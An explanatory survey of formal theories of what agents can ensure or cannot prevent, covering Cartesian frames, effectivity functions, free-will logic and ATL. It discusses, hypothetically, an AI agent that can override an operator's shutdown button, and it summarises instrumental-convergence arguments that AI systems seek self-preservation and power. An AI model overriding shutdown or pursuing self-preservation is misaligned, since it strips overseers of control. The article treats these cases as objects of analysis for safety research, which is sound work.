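# Controllability and avoidability: formal accounts of what an agent can bring about and what it cannot prevent

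## Agents, strategies and events: the basic ideas

Controllability and avoidability describe how much of what happens is up to an agent. An event is controllable for an agent if the agent can make it happen and can also prevent it, no matter what anyone or anything else does. An event is unavoidable for an agent if none of the agent's plans is sure to prevent it. For example, a driver controls whether the car's headlights are on. Hail is unavoidable for the driver, even on a day when none falls, because nothing the driver can do rules it out.

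Game theorists have long used lists of such events to describe the power of voters and committees, and logicians study the laws that these lists satisfy. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask similar questions about software agents, partly because some of them expect capable AI systems to seek power whatever their goals. Researchers in all three fields start with what an agent could do, and consider what it wants and what it will do only later, if at all.

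### The parts of the picture

An agent is anything that chooses among options, such as a person, a robot or a committee that votes as a bloc. The environment is everything outside the agent that helps determine the outcome, including other agents and sometimes chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logics for Analyzing Games* (2019) mentions the usual device of adding Nature as an extra player to account for dice, weather and technical malfunctions. The line between agent and environment depends on whose power is being analysed, so the same person can be the agent in one analysis and part of the environment in another.

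A strategy, or policy, specifies an action for every situation the agent may face, including situations that never arise. A chess strategy, for example, contains a reply to every blunder the opponent might make. Because a strategy covers every situation, even a long interaction can be treated as a single step in which the agent picks a strategy, the environment behaves in some way, and the two together determine the outcome. This can be represented as a matrix with a row for each strategy, a column for each behaviour of the environment, and an outcome in each cell.

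We can choose how finely to describe the outcomes, and no level of detail is right in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the Treaty of Rome, under which six countries shared 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, and proposals from the Commission needed 12. There are two outcomes if we only care whether a measure passes, and many more if we also care how each country voted.

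An event is a set of outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome is in the set. The event "France votes yes" contains every outcome in which France does so, whatever the other five countries do. Logicians tend to call these sets propositions (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026, *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*).

### What an agent can do about an event

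The letter *s* stands for a strategy of the agent, *e* for a behaviour of the environment, *o(s, e)* for the outcome the two produce, and *X* for an event. The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| The event X is | In words | With quantifiers | In the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensurable | some strategy guarantees X, whatever the environment does | ∃s ∀e: o(s, e) ∈ X | some row lies wholly inside X |
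| preventable | some strategy excludes X, whatever the environment does | ∃s ∀e: o(s, e) ∉ X | some row has no cell in X |
| controllable | X is both ensurable and preventable | both of the above, with different strategies | one row lies inside X and another lies outside it |
| unavoidable | against every strategy, some behaviour of the environment produces X | ∀s ∃e: o(s, e) ∈ X | every row has at least one cell in X |
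| inevitable | X happens under every combination | ∀s ∀e: o(s, e) ∈ X | every cell is in X |

The words ensurable, preventable and controllable come from Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which builds a theory of agency on matrices of this kind. The underlying idea is older. In 1982 the game theorists Moulin and Peleg introduced effectivity functions to study voting in committees. An effectivity function lists, for each group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force the result to fall within. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's treaty example, no single country can impose or rule out anything on a Commission proposal. France, Germany and Italy have four votes each, so together they have the 12 needed to impose whatever they agree on.

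By definition, preventing an event means ensuring that it does not happen, so what an agent can ensure determines what it can prevent, and therefore what is unavoidable for it. An agent that can ensure an event can also ensure any larger event that contains it. For example, an agent that can ensure there is rye bread can ensure there is bread. An event that cannot happen is trivially preventable, since every strategy excludes it.

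An event is "unavoidable" here if the agent cannot guarantee that it won't happen, although in ordinary speech the word suggests that the event will happen. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) studies this lack of a guarantee as a subject of its own and distinguishes it from actual failure, among other things. An agent may be able to ensure an event but never try to, or may aim at an event it cannot ensure and succeed by luck.

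An outcome can be unavoidable for one agent even though the opposing agent cannot ensure it. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. A mismatch is unavoidable for the first player, because whichever side they choose, the second player may choose the opposite one. But the second player cannot ensure a mismatch, because they don't see the first player's choice either. The two claims differ in the order of their quantifiers. An outcome is unavoidable if for every strategy there is some behaviour that produces it, and that behaviour can vary with the strategy. Ensuring an outcome requires one fixed choice that produces it whatever the other player does.

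### The button

Suppose an operator has a button for shutting down an AI agent. The operator can press it or not, and the agent can comply with the button or override it. The agent shuts down only if the operator presses the button and the agent complies.

| | Operator presses | Operator does not press |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent complies** | off | on |
| **Agent overrides** | on | on |

We first delete the bottom row, so that the agent can only comply. The operator now determines the outcome. Pressing the button guarantees "off" and leaving it alone excludes "off", so "off" is controllable for the operator. The agent has only one strategy, and either outcome can occur under it, so both "off" and "on" are unavoidable for the agent.

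If we restore the override row, the agent can prevent "off", since overriding keeps it on whatever the operator does. The operator can no longer ensure "off", because a press works only if the agent complies. Controlling an event requires being able both to ensure it and to prevent it, so the operator controls no event here.

| Version | Event | For the agent | For the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
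| Comply only | off | unavoidable, not ensurable | controllable |
| Comply only | on | unavoidable, not ensurable | controllable |
| Comply or override | off | preventable, not ensurable | preventable, not ensurable |
| Comply or override | on | ensurable, unavoidable | ensurable, unavoidable |

In the lower half of this table, the operator has lost control of "off", but the agent has not gained it. An agent that wanted to be switched off could comply, but the operator might not press the button. In the full game, each party can veto "off", and neither can bring it about alone, though they can together. Wang uses a game with the same layout, in which one outcome requires both players to choose the same particular action, to show that two parties may each be unable to ensure something they can ensure together.

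The operator's loss follows from a general law that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls consistency of powers. If one player can force an outcome, no other player can force its opposite, so once the agent can force "on", nobody else can force "off". The law concerns what the agent can do, so it holds even if the agent always complies. If the agent could have overridden the button, the operator controls nothing in the defined sense, even if the button worked all thousand times it was pressed. Whether this is a defect in the definition or exactly what it is meant to capture depends on how far one trusts the agent.

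The definitions do lose some information, though. If the button were disconnected, every cell of the matrix would read "on". Each party could still ensure "on" and prevent "off", and neither could ensure "off". For each party taken separately, the ensurable and preventable events are therefore the same whether the button is disconnected or works but has an override.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar loss with two robots at a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to the junior robot, which can only choose "open" or "close". In one version delegation works, and in another it is broken, so the gate closes whenever the senior robot delegates. The ensurable events are the same in both versions, for each robot and for the pair. The senior robot can guarantee an open gate or a closed one, and the junior robot can guarantee neither. To tell the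 versions apart, Chen and colleagues record the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves possible, which they call an actual power. Delegating leaves both "open" and "closed" possible when it works, but only "closed" when it is broken. Complying with the off button is a kind of delegation in this sense, because it leaves the choice to the operator.

### The exits

Another small case involves no opponent and no chance. An agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door opens into a room whose only exit leads to a final state, A. The right door opens into a room with three exits, which lead to three other final states, B, C and D, and the agent may take any exit. The agent cannot go back through a door, and it stays forever in the final state it reaches.

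Since a strategy is a complete plan, it specifies both a door and an exit from the right-hand room, even when the door is the left one. There are therefore six strategies but only four outcomes. From the hall, each of the four final states is controllable. Once the agent has gone left, A is inevitable. Once it has gone right, A is unreachable, but B, C and D are each still controllable.

The agent can reach three final states from the right-hand room and one from the left, and the one on the left is not among the three, so either choice rules out at least one final state. Most people would say that the right-hand room leaves the agent with more power, but that judgment requires deciding how to count or weigh options that don't overlap.

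### States, rewards and lotteries

Computer scientists usually describe cases like the exits as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a policy can assign one action to each state. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) begin with an MDP without rewards, which contains only what the agent can do. They illustrate their theory with a diagram that resembles the exits, in which an agent can go left or right and has richer options on the right.

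A reward function defines the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. At every step, the agent receives the number for the state it is in as its reward. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

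In the exits example, suppose C is worth 1 per step, every other state is worth nothing, and γ is 0.9. The agent is in the hall at step 0, in the right-hand room at step 1, and in C from step 2 onwards. It collects 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ and so on, a total of 8.1. An agent that cared only about A would also get 8.1, by going left. All the final states are two steps away, so discounting does not favour either door.

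A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision trees that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events with fixed probabilities. Every strategy in such a tree yields a lottery. For example, an agent that goes right and then tosses a fair coin to choose between B and C produces a lottery that gives each a probability of one half.

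Lotteries include the probabilities of outcomes, which the definitions of ensurable and unavoidable leave out. Suppose a faulty relay operates the button. For an agent that can only comply, "off" is unavoidable whether the relay presses the button one time in a hundred or 99 times in a hundred, but the probability of "off" is 0.01 in the first lottery and 0.99 in the second.

### Instrumental convergence

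Much of the recent interest in formal accounts of power goes back to Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the digits of pi without end. An instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom's claim might seem to make it hopeless to predict what an unfamiliar AI system would do.

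Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". One of Bostrom's examples is self-preservation. An agent whose goal is to count sand can keep counting if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival. Another example is keeping one's present final goals, since an agent is more likely to serve them later if it still has them.

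Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in this sentence: Goal Realization, that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, which is a further step that someone could accept or reject.

Tarsney observes that power has little explicit role in Bostrom's paper. Later writers introduced it because they saw survival, resources and information as ways of having power or getting more. The claim that power is useful for almost any goal sounds plausible, but it is hard to test in that form. If "power" just means being well placed to get what one wants, the claim is true by definition. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow making this complaint.

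The phrase "a wide range of goals" is also hard to define. In the exits example, an agent that wants A should go left and an agent that wants C should go right, but deciding which exit suits most goals requires some way of counting or weighting them. Turner and colleagues give another reason for wanting a formal theory, which is that informal argument had not settled whether intelligent machines would seek power. Some researchers expect that they will, while others suspect that this expectation comes from imagining machines as people.

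A proper test therefore needs a definition of power that can compare two situations without referring to what the particular agent wants. The two situations might be the left room and the right room, or having an override and lacking one. The test then needs a separate calculation of how often agents with different goals would choose the situation that ranks higher.

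## Events an agent cannot prevent in a single choice

One way to define an agent's power without mentioning its goals is to list the events it can ensure. The limits of its power are then the events it cannot prevent. The agent chooses once among complete strategies, so timing and the order of moves matter only because they affect which strategies are available.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives a reason to describe agents by what they can force instead of by their outputs. When a person talks, the output could be the mouth movements or the words, and a description by outputs requires choosing one. Describing what the speaker can force avoids this choice, because the speaker can force facts about both and everything that follows from those facts.

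### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each set and returns a world, meaning an outcome. The frame is therefore the matrix of the previous section, with a row for each member of A and a column for each member of E. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents it as a generalisation of the matrix used in decision theory. Decision theorists normally take the available acts as given and ask which is best, whereas a Cartesian frame is a tool for studying the acts themselves. Two rows with the same entry in every column count as the same act.

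Each way of dividing agent from environment gives a different frame. A company's sales department is an agent in one frame, part of a larger agent in the company's frame, and part of the environment in the finance department's frame.

The standard example concerns an umbrella. UR is the world in which the agent has an umbrella and it rains, NS is the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on. M is a world in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born.

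| Strategy | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| always carry | UR | US | M |
| never carry | NR | NS | M |
| carry only in rain | UR | NS | M |
| carry only in sun | NR | US | M |

This table contains three frames. If the agent cannot see the weather and there is no meteor, the frame consists of only the top two rows and first two columns. The agent can ensure "umbrella", which is the event {UR, US}, and "no umbrella", which is {NR, NS}. Both events are controllable because each excludes the other, and no other event is controllable.

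If the agent can see the weather before deciding, all four rows exist. Two more events become controllable: {UR, NS}, in which the umbrella matches the weather, and {NR, US}, in which it doesn't. In the frame, carrying and not carrying are no more basic than matching and mismatching the weather. Matching and mismatching can be described as policies built from carrying and not carrying, but "always carry" can equally be built from "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather".

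Adding the meteor column removes all of the agent's control. Every row now contains M, so the agent cannot prevent any event that includes M or ensure any event that excludes M. No event is therefore both ensurable and preventable. The agent can still ensure {UR, US, M}, which means "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". The counts below for each kind of event include the empty event and the event that contains every world.

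| Frame | All events | Ensurable | Unavoidable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather unseen | 16 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| weather seen | 16 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| weather seen, meteor possible | 32 | 9 | 23 | 0 |

The last row shows a problem with equating an agent's power with the events it can control. Any realistic frame that is detailed enough will have a column like the meteor's, in which the agent's choice makes no difference, and one such column leaves the agent controlling nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* offers two solutions. One is an operation called "assume", which deletes the column, so that the agent has controllable events on the assumption that no meteor strikes. The other is to count ensurable events, rather than controllable ones, as what the agent can do, and their number in the table stays at nine when the meteor is added.

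### How ensurable and unavoidable events determine each other

In each row of that table, the ensurable and unavoidable events add up to the total. This is no accident. Write R(s) for the set of outcomes that appear in row s. An event X is ensurable if some R(s) lies wholly inside X, and it is unavoidable if every R(s) overlaps X. The following three statements about an event X are equivalent:

1. X is unavoidable.
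2. The complement of X, meaning the event that X does not happen, is not ensurable.
3. X overlaps every ensurable event.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent because preventing X means ensuring its complement. To show that 1 implies 3, suppose that X is unavoidable and Y is ensurable. Some row lies inside Y, and X overlaps that row, so X and Y share an outcome. To show that 3 implies 2, suppose that X overlaps every ensurable event. X does not overlap its own complement, so the complement is not ensurable.

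Conversely, an event is ensurable exactly when it overlaps every unavoidable event. If Y is not ensurable, its complement is unavoidable, and Y does not overlap that complement. The families of ensurable and unavoidable events can therefore each be reconstructed from the other. The unavoidable events determine everything that counts as power in the forcing account, including controllability, since an event is controllable exactly when neither it nor its complement is unavoidable.

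The equivalence of 2 and 3 depends on closure under supersets, meaning that any event containing an ensurable event is also ensurable. If we listed only the rows' own outcome sets, which are {UR, US} and {NR, NS} when the agent cannot see the weather, the overlap test would still pick out the right unavoidable events, but the complement test would wrongly count {UR} as unavoidable. The complement of {UR} is {US, NR, NS}, which is not on the list, yet the agent can prevent {UR} by leaving the umbrella at home.

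Adding options can shrink the set of unavoidable events but never enlarge it. An event that is unavoidable after the addition overlaps every row, including the old ones, so it was unavoidable before. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild describe a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, with outcomes scored by how much the driver likes them. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 in cloudy weather and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. The driver can't be sure of doing better than 5, so "5 or less" is unavoidable. If the driver then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, "5 or less" becomes preventable. It also becomes controllable, because the highway still guarantees it.

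This result assumes that the columns stay the same. If the environment also gains options, the unavoidable family can grow. In the button example, the override adds a row for the AI agent but a column for the operator, which makes "on" unavoidable for the operator.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) extends the comparison to frames whose rows and columns differ. A morphism from frame C to frame D assigns a row of D to each row of C, and a column of C to each column of D, so that the corresponding entries agree. If such a morphism exists, everything ensurable in C is ensurable in D, and Garrabrant interprets this as D being at least as strong as C. By the equivalence above, everything unavoidable in D is also unavoidable in C.

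Many pairs of frames have no morphism in either direction. The two rooms in the exits example are such a pair, because they have no outcomes in common. They can still be compared by the size of their smallest unavoidable event, which is the number of exits someone would have to guard to be sure of catching the agent. In the left room, the agent has one strategy and ends in A, so the smallest unavoidable event is {A}. In the right room, the agent can go to B, C or D, so it can avoid any event that omits one of them, and the smallest unavoidable event is {B, C, D}.

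This comparison matches the intuition that the right-hand room leaves the agent with more power, and it doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But it is crude. In the umbrella frames without a meteor, the smallest unavoidable event has two members whether or not the agent can see the weather, even though seeing it doubles the number of controllable events. The size also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we split C into "C with a hat" and "C without a hat", and the agent chooses the hat, the smallest unavoidable event in the right-hand room grows from three members to four. If we instead split C by weather that the agent can neither affect nor foresee, the size stays at three, because an agent who goes to C cannot rule out "C in sunshine", so the event needs to include only that version of C.

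### Observing and controlling

In a Cartesian frame, no event can be both observable and controllable, so an agent that sees the weather and can react to rain cannot cause it.

To observe an event is to be able to make one's behaviour depend on it. An agent can observe X if, for any two of its strategies s and t, it also has a strategy equivalent to "s if X, otherwise t". This combined strategy must produce the same outcome as s in every column where its outcome is in X, and the same outcome as t in every other column. The agent that sees the weather can observe rain. Combining "always carry" with "never carry", for example, gives "carry only in rain", which is one of its rows.

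The first step of the proof is that if an agent can observe X, every column lies either wholly inside X or wholly outside it. Suppose instead that in some column the strategy s leads outside X and t leads into X. Consider the combined strategy "s if X, otherwise t" in that column. If its outcome is in X, it must match the outcome of s, which is outside X. If its outcome is outside X, it must match the outcome of t, which is in X. Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists.

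Now suppose that X is controllable. One row lies wholly inside X and another lies wholly outside it, so every column has an entry in X and an entry outside X. No such column can exist if X is observable, so the theorem holds in every frame that has at least one column. The combined strategy is then impossible, not just unavailable to the agent, because an agent that controls X could always respond to X by making it false.

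If an event X is both observable and ensurable, it must be inevitable. The row that guarantees X gives every column an entry in X, and because X is observable, every column must then lie wholly inside X. If an observable event may or may not happen, the agent can therefore ensure neither the event nor its complement. By the equivalence in the previous subsection, both are unavoidable. For example, rain and sun are both unavoidable for the agent with the umbrella.

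A driver sees whether the headlights are on now and controls whether they are on a moment later. These are different events in a complete history of the world, even though people in everyday life often seem to observe the same things they control.

A bystander with only one strategy can observe every event, because every conditional policy trivially reduces to that strategy. An agent that chooses the world outright, in an environment with only one option, can observe only the empty event and the event containing every world. Even the meteor counts as observable for the agent it prevents from being born. These results make sense only if "observe" means "condition one's choice on", which does not require looking or knowing.

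### Adding up options

One of Garrabrant's two ways of combining frames is the product, in which the environment decides which of the two games takes place and the agent must have a strategy ready for each. The agent that sees the weather, for example, consists of a rainy-day agent and a sunny-day agent. Each chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather determines which one acts. An event is ensurable in the product only if it is ensurable in both games.

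In the sum of two frames, the agent chooses which game to play, and the environment must have a response ready for each. Except in a degenerate case, an event is ensurable in the sum exactly when it is ensurable in at least one of the two games. Garrabrant's post originally made a similar claim about controllable events and called the proof trivial, but Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in the comments. The counterexample has only two worlds, x and y, and two agents with two strategies each.

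| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1**, strategy a | y | x |
| **Agent 1**, strategy b | x | x |
| **Agent 2**, strategy a | x | y |
| **Agent 2**, strategy b | y | y |

Agent 1 can guarantee x with strategy b, but neither of its strategies excludes x. Agent 2 can guarantee y but cannot exclude it. So neither agent controls anything. An agent with both sets of options can guarantee x with Agent 1's strategy b and y with Agent 2's strategy b, which means it controls x.

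Garrabrant accepted the counterexample and deleted the claim, explaining that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurable events. Controlling an event takes two strategies, one to ensure it and one to prevent it, and here each agent contributes one. An event is unavoidable in the sum only if it is unavoidable in both games. The event {x} is unavoidable for Agent 1 alone and {y} for Agent 2 alone, so the only unavoidable event in the sum is "x or y".

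### Coalitions and effectivity functions

Moulin and Peleg's effectivity functions list the ensurable events of every coalition, treating the players outside it as the environment. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, asks which lists of this kind can come from a game. Pauly assumes that the lists are closed under supersets and calls a list playable if it meets four further conditions:

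- No coalition can force the empty event.
- Every coalition can force the event that contains all outcomes.
- All the players together can force any event whose complement is not inevitable.
- If two coalitions have no members in common, and one can force X while the other can force Y, then together they can force "X and Y".

If there are finitely many outcomes, a list meets these conditions exactly when some game in which the players choose simultaneously produces it. The conditions are therefore a complete set of laws for power as forcing, and one can use them to reason about who can force what without describing the actions.

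Pauly also defines two properties that relate what a coalition cannot prevent to what the players outside it can force. An effectivity function is regular if a coalition and the outsiders can never force opposite events, so the coalition cannot prevent anything the outsiders can force. It is maximal if, whenever a coalition cannot force an event, the outsiders can force its complement. When both properties hold, the events a coalition cannot prevent are exactly those the outsiders can force. Every game is regular, but matching pennies is not maximal, so one player can be unable to prevent a mismatch even though the other cannot force one.

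Pauly also shows that if individual players can already force everything the whole group can force, the game has a dictator, a player whose choice settles the outcome whatever the others do. The whole group can bring about any possible outcome, so for each outcome there must be a player who can force it. If one player could force outcome x and another could force a different outcome y, they could force both at once by acting together, which is impossible. So a single player must be able to force every outcome.

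Closure under supersets has a drawback, which explains why the two versions of the warehouse gate look alike. If delegation is broken, "open or closed" is on the senior robot's list only because it contains smaller events that the robot can force. Chen and colleagues point out that a closed list doesn't show whether a coalition can force two events by the same action or by different ones. An actual power, by contrast, is the exact set of outcomes that one action leaves possible.

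Keeping only the smallest sets on the closed list doesn't recover the actual powers either, because one actual power can contain another. When delegation works, the senior robot's power to leave the gate "open or closed" contains its power to open the gate, so a list of smallest sets would omit the larger power. This omission matters wherever an ability includes leaving something to others. Chen and colleagues cite a logic whose formulas express that a coalition can guarantee one thing while leaving the other players able to bring about each of several alternatives. Ensurable events alone cannot express what is left to the other players.

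Chen and colleagues also look for laws of actual powers comparable to Pauly's. For exactly two agents, four conditions are enough:

- The coalition with no members has at most one power.
- No power is empty.
- Every power of a larger coalition lies inside some power of any smaller coalition it contains.
- Every power of a smaller coalition is a union of powers of any larger coalition that contains it.

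With three or more agents, two coalitions can overlap without either containing the other, and these conditions do not capture all the ways the powers of such coalitions constrain each other.

An event overlaps every set on the closed list exactly when it overlaps every row's own outcome set, so both lists give the same family of unavoidable events. The closed list, however, loses information about whether an agent can leave a matter open.

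### No choice about a coin

Philosophers of free will have arrived at a similar picture of ability. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, treats ability as access to a set of possible worlds. An agent has access to a set if the agent can do something such that, if the agent did it, one of the worlds in the set would be actual. Nobody has access to a set whose only member is a non-actual world, because no action settles every detail of history.

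As with ensurable events, access to a set of worlds carries over to any larger set that contains it, but not necessarily to smaller sets within it. Suppose a dart player has a throw that would hit the target, but only throws that might hit the bull's-eye. The player has access to the set of worlds in which the dart hits the target, but not to the smaller set in which it hits the bull's-eye.

Difficulties arise when we try to reason about what agents cannot prevent. In 1983 van Inwagen introduced an operator N for this purpose, as Hausmann (2025) recounts in *How to Make Beta Better*. "N p" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The operator was meant to obey two rules:

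- **Rule α:** if p is necessarily true, then N p.
- **Rule β:** if N p, and N (if p then q), then N q.

Van Inwagen used these rules in the Consequence Argument, which aims to show that free will is incompatible with determinism. If determinism is true, the state of the world before people existed, together with the laws of nature, entails everything that happens. No one has a choice about the distant past or the laws. Applying rule α once and rule β twice yields the conclusion that no one has a choice about anything.

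In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that the two rules together imply a problematic principle called agglomeration, on which N p and N q imply N (p and q). It is a necessary truth that if p, then if q, then both p and q. By rule α, no one has a choice about this truth. Applying rule β to it and N p gives N (if q, then both p and q). Applying rule β again, with N q, gives N (p and q).

McKay and Johnson's counterexample involves a coin that someone could have tossed but didn't. The coin does not fall heads, and no one has a choice about that, since no one can make a coin fall heads. The same goes for tails. But someone does have a choice about whether the coin falls neither heads nor tails, because tossing it would make that false. So agglomeration fails, and since rule α looks secure, rule β must be the invalid one.

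The example translates directly into a Cartesian frame.

| | Coin would fall heads | Coin would fall tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Toss** | heads | tails |
| **Don't toss** | no toss | no toss |

"Not heads" contains the outcomes "tails" and "no toss". Each row contains one of these outcomes, so "not heads" is unavoidable, and so is "not tails". Their conjunction contains only "no toss", which the agent can prevent by tossing. Families of unavoidable events are therefore not always closed under conjunction, though they are closed under supersets. The frame is also a counterexample to rule β. Let p be "not heads" and q be "neither heads nor tails". Then "if p then q" is false only when the coin falls tails, so it is the same event as "not tails". The premises of the rule hold because p and "if p then q" are both unavoidable, but the conclusion fails because the agent can prevent q by tossing.

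There are two main ways to repair the argument. One, from David Widerker, weakens rule β by requiring the step from p to q to be necessary. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, calls the weakened rule Transfer: if N p, and p entails q, then N q. Unavoidable events obey it because every superset of an unavoidable event is also unavoidable. But the argument then needs the premise that no one has a choice about the past and the laws taken together. The coin example shows why this doesn't follow from having no choice about each separately.

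Van Inwagen himself answers the counterexample by strengthening the operator. He calls a truth "untouchable" if no one has ever been able to act so that it might have been false. Tossing the coin might make it fall heads, so "the coin does not fall heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample no longer applies. In a frame where every column is something that might happen, a truth is untouchable exactly when it holds in every cell. It is therefore inevitable as well as unavoidable, and a conjunction of inevitable events is also inevitable.

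After McKay and Johnson's counterexample, van Inwagen was less sure of the revised rule than he had been of the original. Hausmann argues that the revised rule deserves more confidence because it follows from the standard logic of counterfactual conditionals with some added rules for quantifiers. But the argument now needs the stronger premises that no one can act so that the past or the laws even might have been different, and Hausmann leaves open whether they are true. In the 2025 paper, van Inwagen defends the premise about the past with Carl Ginet's phrase "Our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past", but does not expect to persuade those who reject it.

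The coin is a counterexample only if "having a choice" requires something like a guarantee. *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) argues that the case succeeds only on a certain interpretation of "no choice about", and only if we reject conditional excluded middle. This principle implies that either the coin would have fallen heads if someone had tossed it, or it would have fallen tails. Exactly one column of the frame is then actual, although no one knows which. If it is the heads column, someone could have done something after which the coin would have fallen heads. The paper shows that rule β is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, which includes the principle. The three readings depend on different cells of the matrix.

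| "No one has a choice about the truth p" means | Condition in the matrix | Does it hold of "not heads"? | Closed under conjunction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no one can ensure that p is false | every row has a cell in p | yes | no |
| no one can act so that p might be false | every cell is in p | no | yes |
| no one can act so that p would be false, given the actual column | every cell in the actual column is in p | only if the coin would fall tails | yes |

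Waldrop's own argument is about the word "would". On a popular reading, someone can render p false if they can do something such that, if they did it, p would be false. Suppose that Sally does not toss the coin. She could not have rendered "not heads" false, and tossing the coin would not have given her any more control over how it fell. Now suppose that she had tossed it and it had fallen heads. Most logics of counterfactuals include a principle that Waldrop calls Centering, which implies that in that situation the conditional "if Sally tossed the coin, it would fall heads" is true. On the popular reading, Sally would then have been able to render "not heads" false, simply because of how the coin fell. Waldrop derives a formal contradiction from these judgments and concludes that we must give up either the popular reading or Centering.

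The definition of "ensurable" avoids this problem because it requires one strategy to work in every column, whichever column is actual. An agent that tosses the coin and gets heads still could not have ensured heads. Under this definition, however, unavoidability does not agglomerate, so an agent that cannot prevent p and cannot prevent q may still be able to prevent their conjunction. A list of single facts that an agent cannot prevent may therefore understate what the agent can do.

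### Power over an issue

*Toward a theory of social power* (Goldman, 1972) defines power over an issue in terms of both possible outcomes. For example, an agent has power over whether a bill passes if it would pass if the agent wanted it to pass, and fail if the agent wanted it to fail. An agent who favours a bill that would pass whatever the agent wanted meets only the first condition. Controllability likewise requires that the agent can get either outcome, because an agent that can get only one doesn't decide between them.

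The two definitions can give different results when power depends on circumstances. Suppose that three people vote on a bill by majority, and two of them happen to split. The bill then passes if the third voter wants it to pass and fails if that voter wants it to fail, so the third voter has power over the bill on this occasion by Goldman's definition. But in a frame with a column for every way the others might vote, no voter controls whether the bill passes, since any two voters can outvote the third. The results differ because Goldman's conditions concern what would happen in the actual circumstances, while the definition of "controllable" covers everything the environment could do.

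Frame-based controllability and Goldman's conditions also give different results when an agent fails to act on what it wants. If a clerk knows the combination of a safe but would freeze on trying to use it, a frame that lists "enter the combination" as an option makes "open" controllable for the clerk. Under Goldman's conditions, opening the safe is outside the clerk's power because wanting to open it would not lead to its being opened.

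In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that power need not work through actions, and lists Goldman among the writers who hold that it does. A mafia godfather whose henchmen guess and carry out his wishes gets what he wants without doing anything. Abizadeh's test for power is whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it, with or without any action by the agent. It is not obvious how a Cartesian frame should represent the godfather. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a frame's rows as ways the agent can choose to be rather than as actions, so a godfather who could choose what to wish for would have a row for each wish. If he cannot choose his wishes, they belong to the environment, and the frame does not attribute the henchmen's actions to him.

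Another of Abizadeh's examples is John Stuart Mill, who deplored the legal power that Victorian marriage gave him over his wife. Abizadeh holds that Mill had this power even though he did not want it and may never have used it, since he could have had his way if he had wished. But Mill could not free his wife from the law's restrictions without legal reform. He could therefore control much of what happened in the marriage, but could not prevent himself from having that control.

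## Control over time and the order of moves

A matrix of complete strategies can represent a game of any length, but it doesn't show when an agent gains or loses control. In the exits example, the agent controls whether it ends up in A while it is in the hall, but loses that control with a single step through the right-hand door. To follow such changes, we need to know what each agent can ensure or prevent from every point in the game.

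*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a formal language, usually called ATL, for checking the designs of computer systems whose parts interact with each other and with an environment. Earlier temporal logics could express that something happens in every possible run of a system, or in at least one. ATL can also express that one component can make it happen whatever the others do.

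"Alternating-time Temporal Logic" (ATL) includes an example about processors that share a memory. Engineers had used an earlier logic to check that a given processor could always eventually read and write, but that condition holds even if the processor needs all the others to cooperate. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access on its own.

### Games with states

A concurrent game structure has four main parts:

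- a finite set of players
- a finite set of states, each labelled with the facts that hold in it
- a list of the moves each player has in each state
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves

All players move at once at every step, and play produces an infinite sequence of states, called a history. A strategy specifies a move for every finite sequence of states that may have occurred so far. An event is now a set of histories, such as the set of all histories in which a train eventually enters a gate.

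Alur and colleagues use "enforce" for ensuring an event and "avoid" for preventing one. In ATL, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in front of a description says that the group A can enforce it, meaning that the members have strategies, one each, that together guarantee it. The operator A says that A cannot avoid it. This is shorthand for "A cannot enforce the opposite", so ensurable and unavoidable events determine each other, as they do in a single choice.

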